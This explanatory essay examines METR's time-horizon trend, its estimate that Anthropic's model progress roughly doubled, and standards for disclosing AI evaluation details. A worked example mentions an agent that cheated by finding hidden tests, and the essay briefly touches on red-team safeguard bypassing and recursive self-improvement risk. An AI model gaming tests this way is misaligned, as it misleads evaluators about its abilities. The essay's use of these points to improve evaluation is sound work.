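METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no context could do in two hours, and it does not claim that its tasks represent ordinary jobs. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR says agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

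Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes further differences that METR listed in its original paper. The agents don't have to work or compete with others, and few tasks require efficient use of a limited resource or severely penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far if other kinds of work show a similar trend, but he is right that the time horizons themselves don't transfer to other work. Even the method may not transfer to some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed at it, one by METR on video understanding and one by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of work tasks.

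A constant gap between METR's tasks and real work would make the time horizons wrong without affecting the doubling time. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is therefore the more important part of his objection. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

The choice of threshold seems to explain much of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success rates rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve through the midpoint of each range gives a rough time horizon for each month.

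| Threshold | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those used for the calculation, and two points are too few to test the shape of the curve. But October's figure of 16 minutes happens to match Naam's, and the pattern would explain his result. Agents improved more on the longer tasks, so the curve flattened and the 80% horizon barely moved. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its trend since 2019.

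## Estimating how fast Anthropic's models improve

Any single task suite eventually becomes too easy for the best models. A composite index stays useful longer because it combines results from many benchmarks and can add harder ones as models master the old ones. In November 2026 METR used such an index to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The recent models score above the old trend, but the size of the ratio depends on which models are included in the fit and which earlier period is used for comparison. The index also can't show why progress sped up.

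### METR's access and its two estimates

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, only free tokens, which it spent mostly on analysing data. Anthropic could decline requests and redact anything not public.

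The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains two estimates that are easy to confuse.

| | Benchmark estimate | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Scores of Anthropic's models on its own composite index | Improvement on well-specified tasks |
| Comparison | Since October 2025, against the period before | October 2026, against March 2024 to October 2025 |
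| Central value | 1.9 times | About twice |
| Range | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Meaning of the range | 95% confidence interval | Values that would not surprise METR |

Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held the overall judgement after seeing Anthropic's internal evidence. The benchmark estimate comes from a fit to scores. Other methods METR tried gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Since 1.1 is well below the confidence interval, the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval does not cover.

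### How a composite index works

Anthropic calls its index AECI. It is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the underlying method, which predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function σ is the same logistic curve that METR uses for time horizons. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

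An invented example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, shows how the fit can compare models when one benchmark is too easy to separate them well. An old model scores 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. A new model scores 80% on the hard one and hasn't been run on the easy one. A score of 80% puts a model ln 4, or 1.39, above the benchmark's difficulty, and 20% puts it the same distance below. The new model is therefore 2 ln 4, or 2.77, above the old one. The fit predicts that the new model would score about 98% on the easy benchmark, so the two models would be about 18 percentage points apart there, compared with 60 on the hard one.

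Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling all of them and halving the slopes. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, but neither affects the ratio of two growth rates. That ratio does depend on the assumed logistic curve, which determines how much capability a given rise in score represents. Lewis's objection that benchmarks only rank models still partly applies, because the index's distances between models depend on the curve's assumed shape.

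The protocol behind each score also affects the index. If a small token budget lowers every model's log-odds of success on a benchmark by the same amount, the fit assigns the benchmark a higher difficulty and leaves the estimated capabilities unchanged. If the budget limits new models more than old ones, the fit partly attributes the loss to lower capability in the new models. A scaffold that suits one company's models raises the estimated capabilities of those models alone. As with time horizons, any such error that grows or shrinks with release date changes the trend.

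Near a benchmark's ceiling, small errors in a score correspond to large differences in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to a gain of 0.41 units, and a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to almost the same gain. A few wrong answers in the marking key could hide or create a difference of that size. A fit that minimises errors in the predicted scores reduces this problem because it gives nearly perfect scores little influence. But it relies on the few benchmarks that are still hard for the newest models, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

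### Unreleased models and the slope

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

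Two extra models can produce a change this large. In the invented data below, the old rate of progress was one point a month.

| Months since the trend changed | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Released |
| 3 | 105 | Released |
| 6 | 110 | Released |
| 9 | 115 | Released |
| 11 | 121 | Unreleased |
| 12 | 123 | Unreleased |

The four released models lie on a line that rises 1.67 points a month, so the acceleration is about 1.7 times. An ordinary least-squares line through all six models rises 1.91 points a month, an acceleration of 1.9 times. Neither of the two added models is more than 3 points above the first line, but both are at the end of the series, where a point has the most influence on the slope.

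The analyst also has to date every model in the same way. If the released models are dated by release and the two unreleased ones by the end of training, the unreleased ones appear too early relative to the rest. Dating those two models two months later, at assumed releases in months 13 and 14, lowers the slope to 1.63, slightly below the slope without them.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, had an AI model redraw METR's chart with different selections of models. Two of the unreleased entries share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the current trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay assumes that Model 4, which scored very well, belongs to Anthropic's Mythos family, its largest models.

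If so, some of the acceleration may be a single jump from the move to larger models. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes the first of these, Claude Mythos Preview, as delivering roughly half a year of normal progress in two months. Fitting a straight line to scores that include a jump can give a steeper slope. If a company's scores rise one point a month for a year, with an extra 5-point jump at month six, its scores at three-month intervals are 0, 3, 11, 14 and 17. The fitted line rises 1.5 points a month, although the underlying rate stayed at one point a month.

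However, a jump alone does not explain Anthropic's scores. dprkay found that a jump fits the data quite well only if the slope after it is also steeper, at 1.63 times the slope before Mythos. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise argues that the public models fit a one-off step but that the unreleased ones rule it out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The 1.63 and METR's 1.9 use different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't measure the size of the jump. But extending the 1.9 into next year assumes that none of it came from a one-off gain.

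### A slow comparison period

An acceleration ratio divides the recent rate of improvement by an earlier one, so underestimating the earlier rate makes the ratio too high. With a current trend of 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies a rate of about 15 points a year before October 2025. If the earlier rate had been 21 points a year, the ratio would be 1.4.

METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it gives two possible explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate their capabilities, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores exaggerate their progress and 1.4 is the less reliable figure.

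Scores that are too low around the date of the change flatten the trend line before it and steepen the one after it. For example, a company's models might improve by one point a month for 18 months before that date and 12 months after it. If weak elicitation lowers scores around that date by 2 points, measured progress is 16 points in the first 18 months and 14 in the next 12. The measured rate rises from 0.89 to 1.17 points a month, so progress appears to speed up 1.3-fold although the true rate is constant.

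Anthropic's speed-up may also be one that other companies had earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, points out that this acceleration, in mid-to-late 2024, came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but about a year later. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the industry's rate of progress has not doubled twice.

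### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR also estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This causal claim has weaker support than the acceleration itself. METR calls the estimate a guess, says it had no decisive evidence, and found that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution.

Applied to METR's overall judgement, the 80% means that if Anthropic now improves its models at twice the old rate, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the rate would be 1.2 times the old one. If the true rate is 1.3 times the old one, AI adds only 0.24 times the old rate, and if it is 3 times, AI adds 1.6 times the old rate. AI's contribution would therefore be very uncertain even if METR knew that 80% was exactly right.

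METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. nostalgebraist's explanation could still be right, because a company can move compute from one kind of training to a more productive one without increasing its total compute any faster. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. The two accounts could both be right about different parts of the year.

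The evidence for AI's role includes interviews and surveys in which staff described large gains from using it. In informal Slack polls, some staff estimated that AI made them as much as 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the whole company. If AI made half the work of a research project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would finish only 1.8 times as fast. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.

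More data could help distinguish between the explanations. A late start with reinforcement learning should produce a higher but steady rate of progress, while AI that improves its own development could make the rate keep rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, according to its summary, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. One year of scores is not enough to show whether such an increase will last.

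### Disagreement over the evidence

thezvi takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, in line with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already claimed. The result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for.

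The result may not carry over to real work, because AECI covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. A company that moved effort from messy tasks to gradable ones would raise its AECI faster without improving its models faster overall. Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends exaggerate progress on real research. However, METR also says that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

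Readers can't settle these doubts from the published text. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster. thezvi infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations.

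The exact ratio matters because Anthropic had used a factor of two as a dividing line. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below that factor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

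In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the ratio is above two, so a company that waits for a central estimate above two may act too late.

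## What reporting standards ask for and what published reports disclose

Readers can judge whether a score is a lower bound only if the report gives the protocol, the statistical error and the elicitation behind it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Government AI institutes and academic researchers have published broader guidance. These documents overlap a good deal, but they differ on the token budget, failed elicitation attempts and claims that a model can't do something. Audits show that published results often lack even basic details.

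### Partial and full disclosure under STREAM

STREAM applies to model reports, also called system cards, which developers publish alongside new models. Its three lead authors separately listed what recent reports had left out, merged their lists, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum requirements, and no points otherwise. The table lists the criteria that matter most for lower bounds.

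| Subject | Minimum, for half a point | Needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, and whether one was the released version | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether the evaluators tried to get round them | How hard they tried, or why they did not |
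| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling method, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | Detailed methods, time or token limits, and settings such as temperature |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Other test conditions | Results under major variations, or a statement that there were none | Summary figures for each variation, or a reason for not testing any |
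| Ruling a capability in or out | Whether the score is strong evidence either way | The score ranges that count, the reasons, and whether the evaluators set them before the test |
| Overall conclusion | What evidence would have changed it | Whether the evaluators registered this in advance |

The token budget appears only in the right-hand column, so a developer can earn half a point for elicitation by describing its prompts, tools and scaffold without disclosing the budget. This omission matters little on tests where extra tokens hardly help, as AISI found for HealthBench. McCaslin and colleagues think others could easily extend the standard to cybersecurity. The omission would be serious there, because AISI's estimate of the frontier time horizon in that field rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours with a larger budget.

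STREAM grades only the reporting of an evaluation, so a flawed test can earn full marks if readers can see the flaws. In one of the standard's own sample answers, hypothetical evaluators generate five responses to each question and keep the highest-scoring one, with up to three more responses for questions with low scores. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent responses is correct is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. With three more responses, it is 94%. A user without the answer key couldn't select responses this way, so the score would not be a lower bound on what the model can do for that user. But the sample answer discloses the selection, so a reader can allow for it.

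Reports also need to say what a confidence interval covers. Another sample answer gives a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The interval seems to describe reruns of the same questions, because the spread between runs would by itself give a margin of 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or 5.1 points, almost the same as the reported 5.2. If the test has 48 questions, as in a further example, the margin for new questions of the same kind could be as large as 14 points. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), instead defines the interval in terms of new questions, and gives 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 correctly. Either kind of interval would satisfy STREAM, but only an interval for new questions supports a claim about questions outside the test.

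STREAM also covers claims that a model lacks a capability. In one example, the evaluators decide beforehand that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. They reason that the test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails the test would fail in the laboratory too. Evaluators who use this argument don't have to search through every possible way of doing the laboratory work, but they still need good elicitation on the test.

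A second example shows how much a result can depend on that elicitation. A hypothetical model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. It scores 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and the best of five responses is counted. If this were the laboratory test, the first two scores would rule out the dangerous skill, but the third would not. Because the budget and the selection changed together, a reader can't tell how much of the last 11-point gain came from each.

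Developers must also say how performance might change over the next three to six months as elicitation improves. If they release the model's weights, they must also forecast the next 12 to 24 months. The sample answer predicts that users will improve performance about 1.3-fold within three to four months. That would raise a score of 47.3% to 61%, just over the threshold in the laboratory example. The forecast therefore serves a similar purpose to METR's safety margin, except that the developer has to explain the size of the predicted improvement.

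### Where other guidance differs

Three other documents and a software project address some of the same topics. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, summarises a checklist that the institute wrote for its own researchers. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. ISED's guidance is meant for all evaluators. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers published results into standard records and flags missing information.

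| Guidance | Token budget | Scaffold | Attempts | Failed elicitation | Claims of inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | For full credit only | At the minimum | Sampling method at the minimum, number of runs for full credit | Asks for the methods used, not those abandoned | Scores that rule out a capability, evidence against the conclusion, and a forecast |
| AI Security Institute | Considers the computing available to different attackers | Advice on building one | Lists choosing the best of several responses as a technique | Researchers report negative results to colleagues | Aims to avoid underestimating risky capabilities |
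| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Asks for the reasoning setting, and refers readers elsewhere for agents' budgets | Refers readers elsewhere | Number of trials and how the score combines them | Asks for a record of discarded settings | Leaves interpretation out of scope |
| ISED | Only as part of the model's "settings" | Only as part of the system's description | Whether the test represents one try or hundreds | Not listed | Asks for limits on where results apply |
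| Ghosh and colleagues | Output limit, plus overall limits for agents | For agents | Scoring rule, such as success on the first attempt | Leaves this to linked records, such as preregistrations | Known limitations of the benchmark |

The network's document fills a gap in STREAM by asking evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. Without this record, a reader can't tell whether a team tried one scaffold and may have missed much of the model's ability, or tried ten and reported the best score, which may have been luck. The record also gives some support to a claim that a model can't do a task, because it shows which obvious improvements failed.

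The network recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets, so that prompts and settings that did well by luck do not inflate the final score. Evaluators use two to five items for a first look at the model's behaviour, 70% to 80% for choosing prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Using fewer items for the final score makes it less precise. On a benchmark of 100 questions, perhaps 25 would remain for the final run, and at a score of 70% the standard error would be 9.2 points instead of 4.6. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items usually matters more than the share, so evaluators with a large benchmark can tune on a smaller part of it.

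The network also recommends always scoring every model the same way. Prompts and other settings should be the same when the evaluator wants to know how models respond to identical conditions, but may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. This extends the distinction between common-scaffold and best-scaffold scores to the whole protocol.

The network's document excludes agents from its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them. Large budgets and elaborate scaffolds matter most for agents, so evaluators of agents need a second source, such as METR's example protocol. STREAM covers agents' scaffolds and tools but has no criterion for reporting whether scores had plateaued as resources increased. A developer could supply this information by reporting results at two or more resource limits as alternative test conditions.

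### Official requirements in the EU and the United States

Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act must then meet its requirements. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test, and external validity means that results under test conditions carry over to real conditions.

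All three depend on elicitation. A cyber test capped at 2.5 million tokens has poor external validity for an attacker who would use 50 million. An outside team can't reproduce a score without knowing the scaffold and the budget. But reproducibility alone does not make a score informative, because another laboratory can reproduce a badly elicited result exactly.

The US standards agency NIST published a draft on benchmark evaluations of language models, AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a step towards voluntary practices for evaluators. The draft covers elicitation under the name "performance optimisation". The international network based its own document partly on this draft.

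Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, tests a family of statistical models for measuring the uncertainty of benchmark scores. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the statistical models often measured this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better error bars are useful, but they can't correct a score that is low because the evaluators set a small budget or chose a poor scaffold.

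### What audits of published results found

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. For most benchmarks, two analysts independently graded every relevant criterion. All three researchers then resolved the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so the audit does not independently test whether the standard's criteria are right.

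Of the 23 applicable criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. Fewer criteria were met for any single benchmark. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented benchmarks, the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. No report fully described its elicitation, gave an example question, or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion about risk.

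One omission hid an improvement from o1 to the later o3. OpenAI's report gave both models 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, using a version in which they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which models must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A trend fitted to the 59% scores would show no progress. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version was close to its ceiling.

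Comparisons with people can also hide differences in protocol. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest. But they point out that the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that part of the comparison favors the model.

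Evaluation Cards surveys far more results, 101,843 for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, but examines each less closely. Ghosh and colleagues checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule came with a minimum set of details needed to repeat the test. At least one detail was missing for 96.5% of combinations. The maximum number of tokens was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, for 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, every record lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

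The survey draws on leaderboards and databases, so it may count a detail, such as a limit, as missing when the developer states it only in a technical report. Anyone who compares models on the leaderboard still won't see that detail. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic details and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

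Readers can rarely check one source against another. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be noise, because the 5% threshold does not account for chance. Others may come from different budgets, prompts or scaffolds, but nobody can tell which without those details.

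Another problem is that readers of academic papers often apply results for one old model to AI in general. *Frontier Lag* covers papers on medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning from January 2022 to April 2026. The researchers identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, out of 112,303 candidates. They could place the models in 12,668 of these on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compare them with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, or about two doublings of the time horizon by Naam's rule of thumb.

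The size of this gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a test date, and the researchers had to estimate it for the rest. In the 746 papers with a stated test date and a rated model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. If the estimated dates are too late, they make the gap look too large, because better models would have come out between the actual and estimated dates. But teams that record their test dates may take more care to use recent models, so the smaller figure may not apply to the whole literature.

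The findings on disclosure don't depend on this estimate. Among full-text papers that tested reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. Of all abstracts, 52.5% drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. If researchers test one small model without tools or reasoning and then write in their abstract that AI fails at medical diagnosis, they are treating a loose lower bound as proof that the whole technology can't do the task. The audit doesn't show that a newer model would have passed, and its authors leave that question to future replications.

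There is little sign that disclosure has improved since. Frontier Lag cites the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, although the average can also change when the index revises its criteria or its list of companies. OpenAI's September 2026 results table for GPT-6 Astra did not disclose that the other models had run without Astra's memory features. A standard that checks each score separately could miss this kind of omission, because it affects the comparison between models.

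### One headline score written out in full

Suppose that the laboratory in the opening example announces that its new model, X, "repairs 70% of software faults". This leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to use the figure. With some further invented details, a full version might read:

> Model X repaired 70 of 100 faulty programs, with one attempt and up to 1 million tokens for each. The 95% interval for similar programs is 60% to 78%. The average run cost $2. The laboratory tested the released version at its highest reasoning setting, with normal safeguards, and saw no refusals. The scaffold was a simple loop with a command line and a file editor. The agent could run each program but received no feedback from the hidden tests, all of which a repair had to pass to count. Staff read the 72 runs that passed and counted two as failures because the agent had found the hidden tests.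 The score was 69% at 500,000 tokens, and four of the failed runs used all 1 million. Two people spent three weeks on elicitation, using 40 separate practice programs. They tried two scaffolds and six prompts and kept the best combination. A separate planning step did not help. They did not try fine-tuning or choosing among several repairs.

The first paragraph contains the conditional claim, much like AISI's sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5. It supports "at least 60% of similar programs" if staff found all the cheating and the hidden tests reject wrong repairs.

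The third paragraph reports whether the score has plateaued, as far as 100 runs can show. The last doubling of the budget added one success, a rate of 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is still rising by AISI's test. But only four of the failed runs ran out of tokens. If a larger budget left the other runs unchanged, it could add at most 4 points, so this agent would need something other than more tokens to do much better.

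The last paragraph helps readers judge what might still raise the score. Fine-tuning or a way of choosing among several repairs could raise it, and three weeks is a modest effort. The laboratory should therefore not claim that Model X cannot repair the other 30 programs. To support that claim, it would have to try the missing methods, sort the remaining failures by cause as METR's guidelines recommend, and state that it knows of no easy improvement.

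The statement is also not evidence of progress. To measure progress, the laboratory would have to rerun last year's model with the same budget and an equally thorough search for a good scaffold.

### Cost, secrecy, misuse and length

Developers often write model reports under tight commercial deadlines, and a long checklist could take time away from testing. McCaslin and colleagues reply that following STREAM mostly involves describing work evaluators have already done. They found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and they supply a three-page template. Their reply is convincing for the budget, the prompts and the number of runs, which evaluators should already have on record. Human comparisons and extra test conditions can require new and expensive work, but developers who leave them out can get credit under STREAM for explaining why. A developer without a human comparison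 must also offer another reference point.

Ghosh and colleagues are more doubtful about checklists. They argue that new forms duplicate work and that evaluators have not widely adopted them, so their software collects information from existing sources instead. That saves effort, but software can't recover a token budget that nobody published, and their own survey shows how often such details are missing. The two approaches work best together, with evaluators recording the details once in a form that software can read. The international network doesn't say which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. The token budget, scaffold, number of attempts and scoring rule are good candidates, since they cost almost nothing to report and can change a score a great deal.

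Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding details of fine-tuning or training data than for withholding a token limit. STREAM allows developers to leave out sensitive information if they show it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement about it. The statement helps only if it describes what the party saw and concluded. This solution has limits, since readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic still can't weigh the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

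Some details could also help people misuse a model. A list of prompts that bypass safeguards would serve as instructions, and the questions in a biological test might contain dangerous information. ISED recommends different versions of a report for different audiences. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted institutions would get more sensitive material under controls, and developers would get details of the weaknesses they need to fix. Evaluators can usually report how much effort they made without describing their methods. One of STREAM's sample answers gives the time a red team spent developing techniques for bypassing safeguards, 240 hours, and the number of techniques of each kind, without explaining any of them.

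Another risk of publishing test questions is that developers may train later models on them. ISED advises evaluators who want to reduce this risk substantially to keep a large share of the questions private. Reed and colleagues think readers could still learn much about a test's difficulty and relevance from a single example, with dangerous parts removed if necessary.

Full disclosure for dozens of benchmarks could produce a report that few people read. The policy specialists whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions because they had little time for technical detail. Evaluation Cards therefore has two views of the same record. The summary view might include a plain statement that nobody has documented how the evaluators prompted the model, while the research view lists the missing settings. STREAM also lets developers describe conditions once when several tests share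 them. A short summary is safe if it keeps the main conditions next to the number, but the British government's announcement of AISI's trends report did not do this.

ISED warns that a rigid template may encourage evaluators to meet its requirements without informing the reader. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this with specific questions, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. Such questions make vague answers easier to spot, but they don't help detect false ones. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars as a reason for stronger norms of openness, but Volkswagen could have lied in a written disclosure too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and scoring, together with the model version, code and settings.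 An outside reviewer with those logs could check whether the evaluators ran the test that their report describes.
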